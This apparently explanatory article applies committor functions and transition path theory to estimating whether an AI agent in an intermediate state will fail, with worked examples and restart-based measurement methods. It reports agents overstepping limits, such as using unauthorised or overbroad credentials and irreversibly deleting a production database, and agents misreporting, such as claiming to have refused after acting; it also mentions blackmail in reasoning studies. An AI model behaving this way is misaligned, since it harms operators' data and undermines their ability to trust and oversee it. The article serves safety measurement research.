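# Committor functions and transition path theory for predicting agent failure from intermediate states

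## What a committor is, with a worked example

A committor is the probability that a partly random system, starting from a given state, reaches one set of states before it reaches another. The idea comes from chemical physics, where the two sets are usually the start and end states of a reaction or of a change of shape, such as the folding of a protein. The committor of a half-folded protein is the probability that it finishes folding before it returns to its unfolded state. Transition path theory, a mathematical framework developed in the 2000s, uses committors to calculate how often such changes happen and by which routes.

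AI agents pose a similar problem. An agent here is a language model that works through a task over many steps, running commands, reading files and calling other software. It mostly does ordinary work, but occasionally enters an intermediate state that is neither ordinary nor yet a failure, and it usually recovers. The committor of such a state is the chance that the agent reaches failure before it returns to safe operation. Few researchers who study agents use the term. They mostly measure related quantities, such as the prefix value, which is the chance that an agent completes its task within the remaining budget if someone resumes it from a given history. Most of the failures they study are unfinished tasks, which are much more common than seriously harmful acts.

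### Runs, states and hitting times

We can model a run of the agent as a sequence of states X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, one for each step. Each state describes what the agent has done so far, what access it has, and the condition of its files and accounts. The sequence is random because language models normally choose each word by a weighted random draw, and the websites, programs and people that the agent deals with do not respond the same way every time. Two runs from the same state can therefore lead to different later states.

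The basic theory assumes the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. The probability of moving from state x to state y in one step is then a fixed number P(x,y). A sequence of states with this property is called a Markov chain. Whether a real agent has the property depends on how much the description of a state includes. A label like "editing a file" will rarely be enough, because what a language model does next can depend on anything in its transcript.

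Next, mark out two sets of states that do not overlap. The safe set holds the states that count as normal operation, and the failure set holds the states that count as the failure in question. Every other state is intermediate. The first hitting time of a set is the number of the first step at which the run is in that set, counting from step 0, and it is infinite if the run never gets there. Write T(fail) and T(safe) for the hitting times of the two sets. The committor of a state x is

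q(x) = Pr( T(fail) < T(safe), given X₀ = x ).

*Extending Transition Path Theory* (Helfmann, Ribera Borrell et al., 2020) defines the committor this way for systems that move in discrete steps, the natural setting for an agent.

A run that starts in the safe set has T(safe) = 0 and can't reach the failure set before then, so q = 0. A run that starts in the failure set has T(fail) = 0, so q = 1. An agent with q = 0 may well leave the safe set on its next step and go on to fail, because q only covers the run until it first reaches either set, which here happens at time 0.

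### The equation for q

For an intermediate state x, neither hitting time is 0, so the run has to take at least one more step before anything is settled. Split the probability according to where that step leads:

q(x) = Σ P(x,y) · Pr( T(fail) < T(safe), given X₀ = x and X₁ = y ),

where the sum runs over all states y. By the Markov property, the information that the run was in x at step 0 is worthless to anyone who knows that it is in y at step 1. And because the transition probabilities stay the same from step to step, a run that is in y at step 1 has the same prospects as a run that starts in y. The last factor is therefore just q(y), and the equation becomes

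q(x) = Σ P(x,y) q(y) for every intermediate x, with q = 0 on the safe set and q = 1 on the failure set.

This gives one linear equation and one unknown for each intermediate state. The solution is unique if a run from any intermediate state eventually reaches one of the two sets. If an agent could circle among intermediate states forever, the analysis would need more care, because "fails first" and "returns first" would no longer cover all the possibilities.

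The committor q of an intermediate state is the average of q over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. In the simplest continuous case, a particle diffuses between two walls with no force on it, and q rises in a straight line from 0 at one wall to 1 at the other. The averaging limits how q can behave as a warning signal, because the expected change in q at the next step is zero over all runs that pass through an intermediate state. Although q rises in runs that end in failure and falls in runs that recover, a score that rises when averaged over all runs from a state cannot be the true committor.

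### A four-state agent

This example is small enough to solve by hand and uses an invented agent that looks after a company's databases. In state S it does normal work. In state W it is working around a blocked step, such as a refused permission. In state C it holds a credential that nobody gave it. In state F it has irreversibly deleted data. The safe set contains only S, and the failure set contains only F. Each row of the table gives the probabilities for the next step from one state.

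| From | to S | to W | to C | to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, normal work | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| W, working around a block | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C, holding a credential | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| F, irreversible deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are two unknowns, q(W) and q(C). The row for W gives

q(W) = 0.85 × 0 + 0.10 q(W) + 0.05 q(C),

so 0.90 q(W) = 0.05 q(C), and q(W) is one eighteenth of q(C). The fraction has a plain meaning. When the agent finally leaves W, it goes back to S seventeen times for every time it goes on to C. The row for C gives

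q(C) = 0.60 × 0 + 0.20 q(W) + 0.20 × 1.

Putting q(C)/18 in place of q(W) turns this into q(C) = q(C)/90 + 1/5, and hence

q(C) = 18/89 ≈ 0.202 and q(W) = 1/89 ≈ 0.011.

An agent that has started to work around a blocked step (W) has about a 1 in 89 chance of deleting data (F) before it returns to normal work. Once it holds the credential (C), the chance is about 1 in 5. The direct step from C to F contributes 0.20 of this. The other 0.002 comes from runs that go back from C to W, reach C again and then delete data before returning to normal work.

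The calculation does not use the transition from S. If S led to W half the time, the agent would be far more dangerous to run, but q(W) and q(C) would not change. The committor measures how an excursion is likely to end, not how often excursions begin. To include that frequency, we can start the count one step later, so that an agent now in S has to fail before its *next* visit to S. The chance of this is 0.01 × 1/89, or 1 in 8,900. *Reactive Trajectories and the Transition Path Process* (Lu and Nolen, 2013) uses the same shift, with a very short delay instead of a whole step, to get the rate at which transitions leave the first set.

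### Other chances of failure

"The probability that this agent fails" can mean several things, and the four-state chain gives quite different numbers for them.

| State now | Fails at the next step | Fails before returning to S (the committor) | Fails within 1,000 steps | Ever fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 10.5% | 100% |
| W | 0 | 1.1% | 11.5% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 20.2% | 28.6% | 100% |

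The last column gives h(x), the chance of ever failing from x. It obeys the same averaging equation as q, with h = 1 on F, but h is not set to 0 on S. The row for S is h(S) = 0.99 h(S) + 0.01 h(W), so h(S) = h(W). The row for W then makes h(C) equal to both. If we call this common value h, the row for C becomes h = 0.80 h + 0.20, so h = 1. An agent that runs forever with these probabilities will eventually delete something, after 89 excursions on average. Because h is 1 in every state, it does not distinguish a run in trouble from one that is going well.

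*Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) compares the equations for the committor with those for the probability of ever reaching a single set. The only difference is that the committor equations also fix q = 0 on the second set. Setting q = 1 in every state solves the single-set equations in any Markov chain, even one where failure is far from certain, so the paper takes the smallest non-negative solution. It also shows how to express the committor as the probability of ever reaching a single state, by adding two exit states, one for each set, and sending the process to the matching exit as soon as it touches either set. The committor is then the probability of leaving by the failure exit. For this reason, the "absorption probability" reported in some work on agents is a committor, or something close to it, depending on whether a return to safety ends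 the run.

The chance of failing within n steps can be calculated one step at a time. With no steps left, it is 1 on F and 0 elsewhere. With n steps left, it is the average of the next states' chances with n − 1 steps left, weighted by the transition probabilities. From W, the chances of failing within one, two, three and four steps are 0, 0.0100, 0.0110 and 0.0113. The four-step chance is slightly above q(W), which is 0.0112, because it includes runs that go from W to S, back to W, on to C and into F. The committor excludes these runs because they return to S before reaching F. Over 1,000 steps, runs that return to S before failing account for nearly all of the risk. The figures for S and W in the table differ by only one percentage point because the current excursion from S adds little to the risk from the many later ones.

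A deadline can also be combined with the safe set, as Helfmann and colleagues do. The committor is then the probability that the run fails before it returns to safety *and* before time runs out. It depends on the step number as well as the state, and we calculate it backwards from the deadline. As the deadline moves later, the committor for W rises from 0 to 0.0100, 0.0110 and 0.0112, approaching 1/89 from below.

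A deadline can change the most likely route between two states, as well as the probability of getting there. In one example, a particle moves at random between two deep wells. With unlimited time, it mostly crosses through a third, shallower well, where it may stay stuck for a long while. When time is short, that route takes too long, and the particle is more likely to cross directly over a higher barrier. Similarly, a tight step budget could change an agent's most likely route to failure as well as its probability of failing.

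A deadline can replace the safe set. *Machine Learning of Committor Functions for Predicting High Impact Climate Events* (Lucente, Duffner and colleagues, 2019) defines the second set as every state at or after a time T. Its committor is the probability that a strong El Niño, a warming of the eastern Pacific, begins in a simple climate model before T. In this sense, the fourth column of the table is also a committor, but for a different pair of sets and with time counted as part of the state. A committor value therefore means little unless both sets are specified.

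In the El Niño model, values of q between 0 and 1 come from the random forcing. Without it, the present state determines the future, so q is 0 or 1 everywhere. Prediction can still be hard, because in parts of the model the zeros and ones alternate in threads so fine that no realistic measurement could tell which one applies. When Lucente and colleagues added enough noise, the threads blurred into a smooth function with intermediate values. For most starting points, the outcome was then uncertain, but its probability was easy to state. With weaker noise, they found regions of fine threads next to smooth ones. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the noiseless case would be a model with its random sampling switched off, working in an environment that always responds identically.

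The chance of failing at the next step is the least informative of the four for early warning. It is zero in both S and W, even though every deletion in this chain passes through W. In C it almost equals the committor, but only because most of the risk from C in this example comes at the next step.

### The committor as a value function

The committor is a value function in the sense used in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. The value of a state is the total reward a system can expect from that state onward if it keeps behaving as it does. Suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for entering the failure set and 0 for everything else, and the episode ends when it enters the failure set or returns to the safe set. The total reward of a run is then 1 if it fails first and 0 if it returns first, so the expected total from state x is the probability of failing first, which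 is q(x). The averaging equation for q is the Bellman equation, the standard consistency condition on values, for this reward.

A high value here means that failure is likely, which reverses the usual convention that high values are good. The reward must also not be discounted. Reinforcement learning commonly multiplies a reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the value of W in the example drops from 0.0112 to 0.0100, while the value of C barely changes, because a failure from W takes at least two steps and most failures from C take one. A discounted value may be useful for some purposes, but it is not the committor, because it combines how likely a failure is with how soon it would come.

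The comparison also shows that q is specific to one agent in one setting. It is the value under the agent's actual behaviour, not the best or worst it could do. A new system prompt, a new model version or a supervisor who steps in halfway can each change the transition probabilities, and therefore q.

Chemists also estimate these probabilities from single outcomes. In *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026) treat each simulated run from a configuration as the toss of a biased coin, with the committor as the probability that the run reaches the product first. They fit a neural network to thousands of such outcomes for retinal, the light-sensitive molecule in the eye, as it twists about one of its double bonds. One run is not enough to determine the committor at its starting point, but the network can learn the committor as a function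 from many runs with different starting points.

### Where the idea comes from

Ma and Li (2024), in *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow*, trace the committor to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on pairs of ions. Two ions of opposite charge attract each other while the surrounding molecules jostle them at random. Onsager calculated the chance that a pair a given distance apart recombines rather than drifting apart for good. In 1978, Nico van Kampen generalised this to any Markov process that moves between two stable states and called it the "splitting probability". The name "committor" came into general use in chemistry only after Du and colleagues in 1998, and David Chandler's group at about the same time, used the quantity to test whether researchers understood a molecular transition.

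To follow a protein as it folds, researchers had tracked quantities that seemed to measure progress. A popular one was the number of native contacts, meaning the pairs of atoms that already touch as they will in the finished fold. Du and colleagues found in a simplified protein model that two shapes with the same number of native contacts can have very different probabilities of folding. Ma and Li therefore describe the committor as the definitive measure of how far a transition has got. The halfway point, which chemists call the transition state, is where q equals one half. The invented agent has no such state because its committor goes from 18/89 to 1 in a single step.

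Several fields arrived at the committor function and gave it different names. *An Introduction To Langer's Theory* (2022) lists "splitting probability" and, for protein folding, p_fold. Lu and Nolen note that it is called the "equilibrium potential" in the mathematical theory of diffusions.

A committor describes the prospects of one state at a time. *Towards a Theory of Transition Paths* (E and Vanden-Eijnden, 2006) uses it to describe whole transitions. The paper considers a very long run that moves back and forth between two sets of states, and keeps only the stretches that go from the first set to the second without returning to the first. The share of time these stretches spend in a given state is proportional to the product of the state's long-run probability, its committor, and its backward committor, which is the chance that a run now in that state was last in the first set rather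 than the second. The same quantities give the net flow of transitions from each state to the next, which shows the routes, and the number of transitions per unit of time. *Transition-Path Theory and Path-Finding Algorithms for the Study of Rare Events* (E and Vanden-Eijnden, 2010) gives the example of a walker who wanders at random through a maze. Even the walks that reach the exit without first going back to the entrance spend most of their time in dead ends, so watching them doesn't help much in finding the way through. In the net flow, each detour into a dead end cancels against the way back out, leaving the shortest path. The calculation needs no sample of successful walks, which is its main advantage when the event is rare, but it does need a process that has the Markov property and settles into a stable long-run pattern.

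## Deciding what counts as failure and what counts as safe again

Someone has to define which of an agent's states count as failure and which count as safe. In chemical physics, researchers can find the folded and unfolded sets by seeing where a molecule spends its time, because it settles into those states by itself. Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino (2026), in *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions*, take the two state definitions as inputs to the calculation. Watching where an agent spends its time won't identify its failure set, because a deletion may take a second and happen once, and whether it counts as a failure depends on what the operator cares about. The committor q depends on the chosen definitions as much as on the agent.

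Mathematically, Helfmann and colleagues require only two non-empty sets with no state in common, and at least one state outside both. For an agent, a person who has only the recorded state must also be able to tell which set, if any, it belongs to. It is easiest to define the failure set first, then the safe set, then the treatment of runs that end in neither, all before looking at results. Adding states to the failure set, or removing states from the safe set, can never lower q, because every run that used to reach failure first still does. Calculating q under a strict and a loose definition of safety therefore gives an upper and a lower limit on q for every definition between them.

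An agent's own description of what it did is poor evidence of which set it is in. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Its scoring therefore combines a fixed check of the recorded tool calls with a language model's judgement of the final answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% and misrepresented what had happened in 11%. Some users noticed the harm only later, or never. People chose to file these reports, so the percentages don't describe agents in general, but they justify labelling states from files, accounts and tool calls, and checking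 again some days later.

### Choosing the failure set

The narrowest common definition of failure is irreversible harm. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. In their scheme, exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A message to a customer fails the last requirement even if the sender can delete it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also separates actions with an exact inverse from those an agent can only compensate for, at a cost, and from those beyond compensation. The operator decides whether a wrong charge followed by a refund belongs in the failure set.

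People draw these lines differently. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings from the draft list of tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Whether a state counts as recoverable also depends on who or what may step in. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed runs of a robot-control model. It found a saved moment that passed the test for recoverability in 14 runs when the robot could only carry on as before, and in 33 when a scripted recovery routine could take over. A definition of irreversible harm should therefore specify who or what may intervene, and what they can do.

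Rule violations that someone can still undo make a larger failure set. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, rely on experts to write such rules by hand for each kind of agent. In the earlier four-state example, suppose that holding an unauthorised credential (C) already counts as failure. Then q(C) = 1, and the equation for an agent working around a block (W) becomes

q(W) = 0.10 q(W) + 0.05, so q(W) = 1/18 ≈ 0.056.

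This is about five times the 1/89 we found when only deletion counted, although the agent behaves identically in both calculations. An alarm set at 5% would go off in W under this definition but not under the deletion-only one. Violations are more common than deletions, so it takes fewer runs to measure their probability. But q is now 1 throughout C, so it cannot distinguish an agent about to use the credential from one about to hand it back.

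Most existing studies define failure as task failure, and the safe set then usually becomes task success instead of a return to normal operation. The reliability model in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), for example, has only two end states, success and fatal failure. With these sets, q is one minus the prefix value, and an agent working normally on a hard task can have a q of 0.6. This makes q a poor measure of harm, because an agent can fail its task without hurting anything, or complete it after deleting something it should have kept.

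Completion needs a careful definition too. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that coding agents sometimes write a correct fix partway through a run and lose it in later edits. These runs count as successes if the success set contains every state in which the tests pass, but as failures if it contains only final states that pass.

### Why the safe set is harder

Setting q to 0 on the safe set assumes that whatever happened before no longer matters. That may be false for an agent that merely looks normal. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that turns on the stove to make dinner and then goes to the porch to fetch a parcel. Fetching a parcel is normal work, but the stove is still on, and the danger grows the longer the robot is away.

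Software agents can leave behind hazards that cause failures later. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes harmless requests that led agents to set up background services, or to change permissions so broadly that directories became unusable. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers a date-formatting tool with its own preferred format. A second agent later calls the tool by the same name, gets dates in the wrong format and produces a faulty analysis, but the log contains only a successful call. Long-term memory can have the same effect. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) discusses the risk that an agent stores something from a passing failure and later treats it as established knowledge.

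One way to detect such leftover changes is to check whether the same later actions lead to the same outcome. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts a computer-using agent as having recovered an earlier state only if it passes this check and the screen matches. Comparing screenshots alone would miss a changed configuration file.

Exact recovery is too strict a definition of safety, however. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, restored an earlier state in under 1% of cases without being told to. An explicit instruction to go back raised success rates across the tested agents by about 18 points on average, but none recovered reliably. If only exact recovery counted, most excursions would last until the agent failed or the run ended, and q would approach the chance of *ever* failing, which was 1 in every state of the earlier example. The safe set can include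 states that differ from the earlier one in ways that don't change the risk. For example, it can usually allow a leftover build folder, but not a leftover password.

### Core sets, minimum stays and side effects

Chemists have a milder version of this problem, because a simulated molecule near the edge of a state can cross the boundary many times without really changing state. *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics* (2024) describes two remedies, both known as coring. One counts a transition only when the molecule reaches a core region well inside the new state, and the other requires it to stay in the new state for a minimum time.

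*The mechanism of RNA base fraying* (2018) assigns the molecule to the last core region it visited until it reaches another, even if it leaves and re-enters the first core several times in between. For an agent, the safe core might consist of states in which it is working on its assigned task, has only the access someone gave it, and has left no unexplained changes outside its project folder. An agent that meets only two of these conditions is in an intermediate state.

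The difficulty with a minimum stay is choosing its length. *Real-time observation of ligand-induced allosteric transitions in a PDZ domain* (2020) bases the choice on a curve of the probability that a protein remains in a state for at least a time t. The curve should fall exponentially if the protein's next move depends only on its present state. Instead, it dropped steeply at the start because many apparent arrivals ended almost at once. The shortest minimum stay that removed this drop was one nanosecond. An operator can draw the same curve from an agent's logs, using the number of steps between each return to normal work and the next departure.

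According to *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012), once a diffusing system has stayed in a region long enough, how it entered no longer matters, and the time until it leaves is exponentially distributed and independent of where it leaves. *A mathematical formalization of the parallel replica dynamics* (2011) bounds the remaining error after time t in the region by a constant times exp(−(λ₂ − λ₁)t), where λ₁ is the rate at which a settled system leaves the region and λ₂ is the next-slowest rate of decay within it. The stay required before an agent counts as safe again should therefore last several times 1/(λ₂ − λ₁). Requiring this stay also makes the number of steps since the return part of the state, because an agent that returned one step ago has a different value of q from one that returned fifty steps ago.

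Waiting suits dangers that fade, such as an agent's preoccupation with a refused command, but not a forgotten password, which still works a thousand steps later. The description of the state should include such lasting side effects as a list of differences from a clean baseline: access held, permissions changed, processes running or scheduled, tools registered, and notes in memory. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that supplies part of this list. It shows the agent what each command did to the files, though not what happened outside them, and holds all changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage.

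A state can also match an old snapshot without being clean. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table, another user added a row, and the agent then undid its work by deleting the table. The database looked as it had at the start, but the other user's row was gone.

### Runs that end in neither set

Many runs stop in an intermediate state because the agent has finished the task or used up its budget. Treating these two endings as separate outcomes is the most informative approach. Helfmann and colleagues note that the theory extends to several sets if we take each set in turn as the target and combine all the others into a second set. This gives a probability for each outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1 if every run eventually reaches one of them. Readers who prefer to count unfinished runs as failures can add the probability of running out of budget to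 the probability of failure.

A fixed budget works like the deadline in the earlier example, so q depends on the step as well as the state. Write qₙ(x) for its value in state x at step n, and Pₙ(x,y) for the probability of moving from x to y at that step. For every intermediate x,

qₙ(x) = Σ Pₙ(x,y) qₙ₊₁(y),

with qₙ = 0 on the safe set and qₙ = 1 on the failure set as before. The calculation also needs a value at the last step for runs that are still undecided. Helfmann and colleagues use 0, which counts running out of time as not failing. Using 1 counts it as failing. For state W in the four-state example, the choice gives 0 or 0.15 with one step left, and 0.011 or 0.015 with three steps left. The committor without a time limit, 0.0112, always lies between the two results, so when they are close the choice hardly matters.

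Studies of task failure generally count a timeout as a failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives a restarted coding agent only the budget that remained at that point in the original run. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) restores a simulated robot at step t and lets it continue for the remaining 520 − t steps. As the deadline approaches, q for task failure then rises towards 1 in any unfinished state, and q for harm falls towards 0 if timeouts count as harmless, even if only the remaining time has changed.

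The subscript on Pₙ means the agent's behaviour can change over time, for instance if it takes more shortcuts when its budget runs low. Helfmann and colleagues also let the two sets change over time. Suppose an agent has permission to use a production system until step 200. Using the system is then normal at step 150 but a violation at step 250.

Short tests of an agent can also miss slow failures. The same effect appears in a five-state example from Helfmann and colleagues, where a window of five steps gave an average of only 0.005 completed transitions per step, far below the long-run rate, because slow routes rarely had time to finish. Runs that a monitor halts are harder to handle than timeouts, because the monitor selects which runs to stop.

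### A coding agent with production access

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credentials problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent tried to fix the problem with a token, a kind of password for software, that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. One command removed the database and the backups stored with it. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that a three-month-old backup survived and that the company rebuilt some later bookings from payment records and emails. The deletion still belongs in a failure set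 of irreversible harm, because some data was never recovered.

The agent at PocketOS went straight to the deletion. An agent could also use such a token harmlessly, save it in a configuration file and return to its task. The invented probabilities below show how that would affect q. In state N, the agent is doing normal work and has no token. In B, a credential problem blocks it, and in T, it is using the token. In L, it is doing normal work again, but the token is still in the file. In D, it has deleted production data, which is the failure.

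| From | to N | to T | to L | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, blocked | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| T, using the token | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| L, token left behind | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 |

Suppose first that normal work is enough for a safe return, so that N and L are both safe. Then q(T) is 0.05 and q(B) is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Now suppose that only N is safe. An agent that leaves L goes to T twice as often as to N, so q(L) = ⅔ q(T). The row for T gives

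q(T) = 0.65 × ⅔ q(T) + 0.05,

and hence q(T) = 3/34, q(L) = 1/17 and q(B) = 3/170. The table also includes a compromise that counts N as safe at once and L as safe after 20 further steps there.

| What counts as safe | q(B) | q(T) | q(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N and L | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| N, or L after 20 steps | 1.2% | 6.2% | 1.9% on arrival |
| N only | 1.8% | 8.8% | 5.9% |

Under the strict definition, the agent that looks normal in L is more than three times as likely to delete the data as the agent that is visibly stuck in B. Under the loose definition, the agent in L has zero risk, but the database is no safer, because a deletion with the leftover token now counts as part of a new excursion. The 20-step wait closes only part of the gap between the two definitions, because the token typically goes unused for about 33 steps. A wait of 100 steps would bring q(T) to 8.5%.

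The task can also end while the token is still in the file. If this has a 3% chance of happening at each step in L, and the chance of staying in L drops to 94%, then from L the agent deletes data in 2% of runs, returns to N in 34%, and finishes with the token in place in 64%. q(L) is 2% if finishing counts as safe and 66% if it counts as failure. Neither figure is much use to an operator who will start the next task in the same workspace, where the token will still work. It is better for that operator to carry the state over into the next task and keep following it.

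### Testing the definitions

The direct test of a safe set is to restart the agent from states labelled safe and see whether some lead to more failures than others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, use a design that could be adapted for this, although they measure task failure, not harm. They collected 198 states left behind by coding agents that had declared a task complete while hidden tests still failed. Five other agents then attempted the same tasks, once from a clean start and once from the leftover state, with the same request and the same tests.

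On DeepSWE, one of the two sets of tasks, the typical leftover state passed 98.4% of the tests. Yet agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they started from leftover states than from a clean start. The agents tended to accept the earlier work as it was, and in most failed runs exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. For tasks involving a whole machine, Li and colleagues restored running processes as well as files. Copying only the files would not keep a background service running.

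Testing a safe set means restarting the agent, with the same next task, from states it reached after an excursion and from states in runs that never left normal work, then comparing how often it fails. If it fails more often after an excursion, the safe set includes states where earlier trouble still raises the risk of failure. In the invented example, 50 restarts from L, each continued until the agent deletes data or returns to N, would have a 95% chance of producing at least one deletion. Real failures may be much rarer, so it helps to count warning signs too. In the example, the agent would use the token again in two thirds of the restarts.

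Some choices will remain arbitrary after this test, so it is best to report q under several definitions. For B, q ranges from 1.0% to 1.8%, and the decision may be the same across that range. For L, q ranges from 0 to 5.9%, and whether anyone looks for the token depends on which value is used.

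## Measuring the committor by restarting the agent

Once someone has chosen the safe and failure sets, the most direct way to measure q for an intermediate state is to put the agent back in that state many times and count what happens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the complete state, which includes the agent's conversation, its files, its running programs and anything else that could affect what happens next.
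2. Restore a copy and let the agent carry on, with fresh random draws, until it reaches the failure set or the safe set. This fresh run is a continuation.
3. Repeat this until there are K continuations from identical copies.
4. Divide k, the number of continuations that failed first, by K.

Physicists use the same method. *Crystal Nucleation Kinetics and Mechanism* (2025) starts 20 simulations from each partly frozen configuration of a liquid, with new random velocities each time, and counts how often the crystal grows to a set size before melting. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (Zhu, Trizio and colleagues, 2025) reviews another use of restarts, called "shooting", which finds new paths by running a simulation both forwards and backwards in time from a slightly altered point on a known path. Agents only run forwards, and their states are much harder to save than a list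 of particle positions.

### How many continuations

Each continuation is an independent trial that fails with probability q, so the estimate k/K has a standard error of √(q(1−q)/K). Take state C from the four-state example, where the agent holds a credential that nobody gave it and q is about 0.20. If 4 of 20 continuations from C fail, the estimate is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.09. A common 95% interval, Wilson's, keeps every value of q that satisfies

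|k/K − q| ≤ 1.96 √(q(1−q)/K),

which here means every value from 0.08 to 0.42.

This error also limits how accurate any prediction of q can appear. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) notes that even a perfect model would appear to have some average error, because the measured values are noisy. With 20 continuations from a state where q is 0.5, that average error would be about 0.09.

If no continuation fails, the standard error formula with k/K = 0 gives zero, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to find the values of q that would make this result unlikely. The probability that all K continuations avoid failure is (1−q)^K. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or roughly 3/K.

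| Continuations, none failing | 95% upper limit on q |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 |
| 24 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 299 | 0.01 |
| 2,995 | 0.001 |

Eight clean continuations are therefore weak evidence of safety. They would happen 16% of the time from C, where the agent is one step away from deleting data. It takes about 300 clean continuations to put q below 0.01, and the test will usually fail unless the true value is well below that. If q were 0.005, all 299 continuations would be clean only 22% of the time.

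### Restoring the state

An agent's conversation is only text, so it is easy to cut back to an earlier step, but its files and running programs are harder to restore. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two have to be restored together, because a program left running still has file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. Resetting a code repository or saving a Docker container (a packaged copy of software and its files) restores the files but not the running programs. The paper's system restores both in about 2 milliseconds on average, compared with 14 seconds for copying the files back and repeating every earlier action.

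Files and conversation are enough to restart an agent if nothing else carries over from one action to the next. *TenonAgent* (2026) lists the conditions for this: every action must run as a fresh process and finish completely, no later action may rely on a background server or an open connection, and all lasting changes must go into known folders. If an agent breaks these conditions, the system keeps the agent's workspace running instead of rebuilding it.

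No snapshot includes the outside world. As *Revisable by Design* points out, nobody can unsend an email or get back the time that has passed. A colleague who has already answered the agent's question will not answer it afresh K times, and a temporary password may expire between the save and the restart. Sometimes the outside state isn't known. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a call to an outside service whose effect remains uncertain.

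Researchers can replace real services and people with simulated ones, but the continuations then measure q in the simulation, which can differ greatly from q in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) generates new replies from saved points in real conversations to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. Mismatch between the resampling setup and real use accounted for much of the prediction error, and for most of it in the categories with the largest errors. Some substitution is still unavoidable for dangerous states. Restarting an agent from C with a working credential would delete real data about one time in five, so the credential must open only a copy of the database.

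### Keeping the agent the same

The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, has to match the original run's because it affects q. At a temperature near zero, the continuations may be almost identical, so K of them would provide little more information than one. If q depends on a deadline, the remaining budget has to match too.

The restart should not add information either. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts two versions of an agent from identical copies of a failed state, which is a good way to compare them, but it tells both that the earlier attempt failed. Their success rates describe agents that have had this warning, not the original agent. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-GEN*, restore a simulated robot and count how many continuations complete the current stage of its task. They draw disturbances such as failed grasps once and reuse them in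 every branch. This makes it fairer to compare two actions, but an estimate of q needs fresh disturbances in each continuation, because q averages over them. (Restarts can also test whether a robot's alarm was justified.)

The best histories to restart from are those the agent produced itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' written reasoning to discourage them from blackmail. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other models or contexts, had little effect on the final decision. Sentences the model generated at that point had larger and more consistent effects. Models may also notice that someone else wrote part of their history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this ability. A misaligned model that could do this reliably might confess to the misdeeds in planted histories but continue those it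 had begun itself.

### Prefix values on SWE-bench

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, by Shen, Tang and colleagues, applies the method to coding agents on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in real software that an agent has to fix. It measures the prefix value of a history hₜ, the record of the first t steps:

V(hₜ) = Pr( success within the remaining B − t steps, given hₜ ), with B = 100.

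As in other studies of task failure, the committor 1 − V is the probability that the agent fails before it succeeds, rather than before it returns to safety. Running out of steps counts as failure, and a continuation does not end when the agent goes back to ordinary work.

Shen and colleagues ran each task eight times and took failed runs only from tasks with two to six successes. This excluded tasks the agent nearly always fails, where the chance of success starts too low to fall much, and tasks it nearly always completes, where a failed run is a rare accident. It left 21 tasks for the main agent, which used Qwen3.6-27B, and 44 for a second agent, which used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

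To rebuild the intermediate states, they replayed each run's recorded commands in a fresh container without network access. After every step they compared the output, the list of changed files and the state of the code with the original record, ignoring differences such as timestamps and temporary file names. They dropped a run at the first mismatch. For the main agent, 70 of 94 runs (74%) passed. Most of the runs that didn't pass printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. Runs from an agent that used live websites would probably fail this check more often.

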